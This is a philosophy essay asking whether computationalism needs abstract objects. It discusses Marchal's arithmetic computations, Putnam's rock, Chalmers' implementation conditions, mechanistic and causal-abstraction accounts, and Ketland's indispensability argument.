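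With these axioms, Marchal is right about universality. If a program halts, Robinson arithmetic proves that some number encodes its run. But it doesn't follow that a run takes place. A chess position can contain a forced checkmate in four moves even if nobody ever plays them. Similarly, "the dovetailer reaches this state at step 1,000" can be true because of what would happen if someone ran it. A truth-value realist who denies that numbers exist can accept every such statement without believing that any computation occurs outside a physical system.

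Even object realism does not establish that arithmetic carries out computations. If numbers exist, so does the number that encodes the run, but that number may only record a computation, as a score sheet records a chess game. Marchal says that arithmetic does more than describe. In his view, carrying out a computation requires a reality in which it is a fact that a register contained the number 5 at time t, and facts about which numbers divide others can play this role as well as physical facts can. He also points out that physicists define physical computation in terms of mathematical computation. But this does not show that mathematical objects compute, just as defining a planet's orbit as an ellipse does not show that the ellipse goes round the sun.

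Marchal's best argument for ignoring the difference is that the person having the experience could not detect it. A simulated person can't tell a simulated city from a real one, and Marchal extends this to computations that exist only in arithmetic. A computationalist already has a reason to think that someone is having the experience when a computer runs the simulation, but this is still in dispute when the computation exists only in arithmetic. Marchal therefore needs a further premise, that relations between numbers are enough for experience. Neither truth-value realism nor the Church-Turing thesis implies it.

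### Standish's hypercomputers

Standish accepts much of Marchal's conclusion about physics, but he has doubted that the Church-Turing thesis is purely mathematical. Standish (2015) argued that hypercomputers are possible in Platonia, citing Deutsch's example of Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms. The hotel could solve the halting problem if the guest in room n ran a program for n steps and sounded an alarm if it stopped. Since mathematics seems to allow this, he concluded that the thesis must be about what is physically possible. Deutsch takes a similar view in *Constructor Theory* (2012), where he says that without laws of physics we cannot state precisely what "every other computer" includes.

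Marchal said that the thesis concerns functions that have a procedure, not real-world computation. This is correct for the thesis of 1936. A hotel that needs infinitely many guests does not use an effective method, so it would not be a counterexample. But Marchal often words the thesis differently. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, he applies it to all possible computers, "material or virtual", so he has to explain which computers are possible. Standish's doubt is a fair objection to that wording.

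Marchal accepts that the computable is only a tiny part of arithmetical reality. This also creates a problem for the claim that computations occur in arithmetic. We can define the set of halting programs in arithmetic, so we can also state in arithmetic what an oracle machine for the halting problem would do at each step. If the truth of statements about a machine's steps were enough for an ordinary computation to occur, it should be enough for the oracle machine's computations too. Arithmetic would then contain hypercomputers as well as the dovetailer, and perhaps minds that no Turing machine could match. Standish notes that computationalism rules such things out by definition, because it includes the Church-Turing thesis. Marchal can set these minds aside by assuming that ours are ordinary programs, but that assumption is part of computationalism and does not follow from arithmetic.

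## Computing brains without abstract objects

Marchal needs arithmetic itself to carry out computations. A computationalist who thinks that mathematical objects do not exist has the opposite problem, which is to explain how anything can compute without them. Philosophers usually say that a physical system computes by implementing a Turing machine or a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, platonists regard Turing machines and algorithms as abstract objects. A platonist could therefore argue that anyone who rejects object realism must give up computationalism too:

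1. A brain computes only if it implements an abstract machine.
2. Implementing is a relation between a physical system and an abstract machine.
3. A relation can hold only between things that exist.
4. There are no abstract machines.
5. So no brain computes, and computationalism is false.

Nominalists hold that abstract machines do not exist, and they have little reason to deny that a relation can hold only between things that exist. Implementing a program is a fact about how a device works, unlike a child's fear of ghosts, which is a state of mind and can be about something that does not exist.

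The doubtful premise is that implementing is a relation to an abstract machine. A table is rectangular because of its own sides and corners, whether or not an abstract rectangle exists. Likewise, "implements this machine" may mean "fits this description". *Computational Implementation* (2016) takes this approach, treating a computational model as an abstract description of a system that reliably follows mechanical instructions. A nominalist can accept the first premise if it means only that a computing brain must fit such a description.

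The nominalist must still explain what makes the description true. *Objections to Computationalism* (Miłkowski 2018) responds to the objection that computers are abstract by pointing out that people can break them or set them on fire. But people can also break rocks, so this reply does not explain what makes a physical object a computer.

### A switch that checks parity

A nominalist can say that a physical system computes if its parts change according to a rule that we can state about the parts themselves. For example, a lever might have two positions and receive either an electrical pulse or no pulse each second.

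| Lever now | Pulse? | Lever next |
|---|---|---|
| down | no | down |
| down | yes | up |
| up | no | up |
| up | yes | down |

Suppose the lever starts down and receives a pulse, then nothing, then two more pulses. It moves up, stays up, moves down and moves up again. It finishes in the up position because it has received an odd number of pulses. After an even number, it would be down.

The table mentions only the lever and the pulses, although a textbook would describe the lever as implementing an automaton with states 0 and 1. We also don't need numbers to explain why the lever checks parity. If we cross off the pulses two at a time, in the order they arrived, each pair leaves the lever where it was. So the lever ends in the up position only if one pulse is left over.

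This definition is too broad as it stands. A river also changes according to rules we can state about its water, and few people think a river computes.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In the 1960s, Putnam proposed one of the earliest accounts of implementation, which philosophers now call the simple mapping account. On this account, a system performs a computation if we can map its physical states to the states of an abstract machine so that whenever the system goes from one physical state to another, the machine's rules lead from the first corresponding state to the second.

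In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no tape, and concluded that computation cannot be the basis of a theory of mind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof, which we can apply to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from outside constantly affects the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. We label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "down", and its states in the other minutes "up". Under these labels, the rock alternates between down and up, like a lever that receives a pulse every minute. With different labels, the same seven minutes would match any other automaton that runs without input.

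Searle argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor Wordstar. In The New York Review of Books, he wrote that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that physical states are symbols only when someone treats them as such. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, his first premise is that if many different kinds of thing could run a program, then anything could. That doesn't follow, just as being able to make a key from many metals doesn't mean that any lump of metal will open the lock.

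Putnam's proof is harder to dismiss because it supplies the labels. The problem is worse for brains than for laptops. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) notes that engineers decide in advance how a laptop's physical states correspond to the states of a computation, but nobody has decided this for a natural system like a brain.

Believing in abstract machines does not help us distinguish the lever from the rock. If the automaton exists as an abstract object, then so does the mapping from the rock to it, and the rock implements the automaton just as the lever does. In the simple mapping account, the abstract machine only supplies labels, which we could also get from a written table.

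### Causes and separate parts

Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels record only what the rock happened to do. A lever that implements the automaton would move up whenever it was down and a pulse arrived, even if conditions around it were slightly different. It would also move as the table specifies in cases that never occur, such as a second with no pulse when a pulse in fact arrives every second. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label.

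Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened rely on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers answered that implementation requires only that the system's changes of state follow laws, as motion under gravity does. This helps the nominalist, who might otherwise have to accept possible worlds in place of abstract machines.

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can match combinations of clock and dial readings to the automaton's states so that every required change would occur, including changes from states that the rock never enters. So this rock implements every automaton that has no input. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

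Adding input makes false implementations harder to construct, because a clock runs the same way whether or not it receives an input. But if a device has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, one machine prints 0 whatever number we give it, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If the first machine had a dial and kept a record of all its inputs, it would count as implementing the second.

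To avoid this result, Chalmers divided the machine's state into parts, like the squares of a tape, and required a separate region of the physical system for each part. The regions must affect one another as the machine's rules specify. False implementations are still conceivable, but each of their regions would have to record the previous states of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers wanted to exclude even these systems but left open how.

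The abstract machine in this account specifies which changes the system must be able to undergo. A written table can also specify them. The conditions that rule out the rock concern only physical causes and regions, so a nominalist can adopt them.

### Models on both sides

Abstract objects seem to play a larger role in a more recent causal account. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare a causal model of the physical system with a causal model of the computation. Each model consists of variables and rules for how they affect one another. On their account, the system implements the computation if we can redescribe and group the variables of the first model so that interventions, such as holding one variable fixed, have matching effects in both models. They call this a relationship between two abstract objects, and add that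 any precise claim that a brain implements a computation must start from a mathematical description of the brain.

Their example is a parity checker with four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. One part checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks the last two, and a third checks whether those two results match. The output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the inputs is even. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the results differ and the output is 0.

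A rival circuit also compares the first two inputs, but it computes the final answer directly from all four, and no single part of it compares the last two. However, its final answer matches the result of the first comparison exactly when the last two inputs match, so we can treat this agreement as the missing part. If we allow such redescriptions, the rival circuit implements the original one.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others about neural networks, which are computer models made of many simple connected units. If we can redescribe the units however we like, then under mild assumptions a large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. A form of Putnam's objection therefore applies to causal accounts too. Geiger and colleagues accept this loose definition of implementation, but think a claim of implementation explains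 a system well only if it helps us predict what the system will do in new cases. In one network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, rotating the space of the units' values was enough to reveal the original circuit, and a rotation is a much milder redescription than the theorem allows.

Describing a planet's motion requires mathematical models, but this does not show that the motion is a relation to an abstract object. The same is true of computing.

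### Computers as mechanisms

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing something, such as pulses, according to a rule. The rule depends only on certain differences between the things processed, so gears and chips can perform the same computation. A river does not compute, because its parts have no such function. If a computer's lever sticks when a pulse arrives, the computer has miscomputed, whereas on a purely causal account it has just computed a different function.

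In the mechanistic account, the abstract machine is only a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an abstract description of a computer describes a concrete system but omits some details, as our table omits the lever's weight. In the blog post *Is computation abstract or concrete*, Piccinini says he finds abstract objects unintelligible and does not believe in them. He drafted an argument against them for his book on physical computation but left it out, so the book is officially neutral.

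*Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* (2012) objects that abstract rules partly determine a computer's function. When a lever that computes parity sticks, it breaks the parity rule, so the rule cannot simply describe what the lever does. The nominalist can answer that the rule comes from the designer's instructions or, in a brain, from what groups of neurons evolved to do. This avoids abstract objects, but biologists may find it hard to say exactly which rule a group of neurons evolved to follow.

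Philosophers also disagree about whether a computational description is just a physical description with less detail. *No computation without implementation?* contrasts this view with one in which computational and physical descriptions form separate hierarchies linked by implementation. Even the second view does not require abstract machines, since both hierarchies consist of descriptions.

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, call it notoriously difficult to say what implementation is. Their 2024 book proposes the robust mapping account, which adds the condition that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the machine state it stands for. A rock warming in the sun fails this test. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, we can tell the first 0 from the second by the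 rock's exact temperature but not by the label. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) similarly requires that a system's physical organisation preserve the changes the computation specifies. By this standard, a droplet does not count as a Turing machine merely because its path depends on its history.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that we don't need to exclude the rock. When we say what a system computes, we rely on a way of regarding it that the context supplies, so what we say can be informative even if every system implements every computation. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, a comment on Anderson and Piccinini's book, compares this to counting. The same object can be one pack or 52 cards, and we choose the count that suits our purpose. That may be enough for scientists who use computational models, but not for computationalists who think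 that running the right program gives a system a mind. As Chalmers points out, if whether a system has a mind is an objective matter, then whether it runs the program must be too.

### Two devices, one program

Suppose a clerk turns a coin over whenever a pulse arrives. The coin and the lever run the same program, and a realist may say that the program they share must be an abstract object. The nominalist can reply by matching heads with "down" and tails with "up". The lever's table then also fits the coin, and anyone can check all four lines. Similarly, two keys can open the same lock because of their shapes, without an abstract key that both resemble. If nobody has written the table, it is enough that someone could. The nominalist relies on the same kind of possibility when stating the Church-Turing thesis.

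Ketland (2020), in *Computation and Indispensablity*, gives a harder example, in which two laptops run different programs and still agree. For a number x and a whole number N, the first program adds up these terms one at a time:

1 + x + x² + … + xᴺ

The second program calculates:

(1 − xᴺ⁺¹) / (1 − x)

For x = 0.5 and N = 10, both print 1.999023. We cannot explain this by matching the programs line by line, because they take different steps. The usual explanation is algebraic. If N is 2, for example, then

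(1 − x)(1 + x + x²) = 1 + x + x² − x − x² − x³ = 1 − x³

and the same cancellation works for every N, so the two formulas are equal unless x is 1. Ketland challenges nominalists to explain the agreement by referring only to physical copies of the two programs, without mentioning numbers, functions or abstract programs.

The nominalist could restate the algebra as a proof about numerals. A person who followed either set of instructions exactly would reach the same result, whatever numerals they typed in, apart from 1 for x. The cancellation then shows that two ways of manipulating symbols give the same result, much as crossing off pairs of pulses explains the lever. A realist could object that the rules for manipulating numerals are reliable only because they are true of numbers.

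The equality of the formulas doesn't fully explain what the laptops do either. A laptop normally keeps only about 16 digits of each number, so when x is very close to 1, the two programs can print slightly different answers. A complete explanation has to include the rules the chips follow.

Ketland's challenge is one case of a more general argument, which he traces to Quine and Putnam, that science cannot do without mathematical objects. Another of his examples is the magnetic field, which he takes to be a function from points in space and time to vectors. If the argument succeeds, nominalism conflicts with physics as a whole, and it is no more a problem for computationalism than for the theory of magnetism. If nominalists can explain how physics works without mathematical objects, they can use the same explanation for brains.

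### Turing machines and the physical world

In 1993, the philosopher Carol Cleland argued that Turing machines cannot do everything that effective procedures do. Horsten and Roelants set out her argument and reply to it in *The Church-Turing Thesis and Effective Mundane Procedures* (1995). Cleland based her account on everyday procedures such as recipes, which she called "mundane procedures". Following a recipe can produce a cake, but a Turing machine is abstract and cannot cause anything. A physical device that implements a Turing machine might bake a cake, but on her view the device is not a Turing machine.

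Cleland also doubted versions of the thesis that concern functions. She imagined an object moving at a constant speed, whose motion pairs each moment with a place. If times and places stand for real numbers, the object computes a function, and other physical processes might compute functions that Turing machines cannot.

Horsten and Roelants reply that if abstract machines have no place among physical things, then everyday procedures cannot operate on numbers. The moving object pairs times with places, neither of which are numbers. Which function it seems to compute also depends on how we assign numbers to them. If it computes f(x) = x when we measure places from one point, it computes f(x) = x + 1 when we measure from a point one unit further back. On Cleland's strict separation, no physical procedure, even one run on a laptop, could compute a function of numbers, so the thesis about such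 functions would be trivially true.

Horsten and Roelants avoid this result by working "up to isomorphism", which means treating things with the same structure as the same. In this sense, a laptop can be a Turing machine. A platonist may say that the structure the laptop shares with the Turing machine is abstract. The nominalist can instead compare the laptop with a person who works through the machine's table on paper. Both are physical, and the lines of the person's record match the stages of the laptop's run. If Cleland is right that abstract machines cause nothing, then even a platonist must explain a neuron's firing by its physical causes.

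*When does a control system compute?* (2026) also describes a computer as a physical system that "instantiates" an abstract object. On this view, we use a computer by encoding an abstract problem in a physical device, letting the device run and reading its final state as the answer. A nominalist can take the problem and the answer to be sentences that someone writes or thinks. For a brain, it is less clear who encodes the problem and reads the answer. *Implementation as Resemblance* questions whether what a computer implements is purely mathematical, and argues that computational architectures also include causes and arrangements in space and time.

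Philosophers usually give separate accounts of mathematical and physical computation. Curtis-Trudel (2020), in *Why do we need a theory of implementation?*, says that they have offered little argument for doing so, and defends the practice by arguing that no single account can cover both. If that is right, nominalists cannot explain theorems about Turing machines just by describing levers and brains. The proof that no program solves the halting problem, for example, covers programs that nobody will ever run. Nominalists would need one account of such theorems, based on tables and records that people could write, and another of brains, based on parts and causes. Platonists would need two accounts as well, because even if every abstract machine exists, they still have to explain which of them a particular brain implements.
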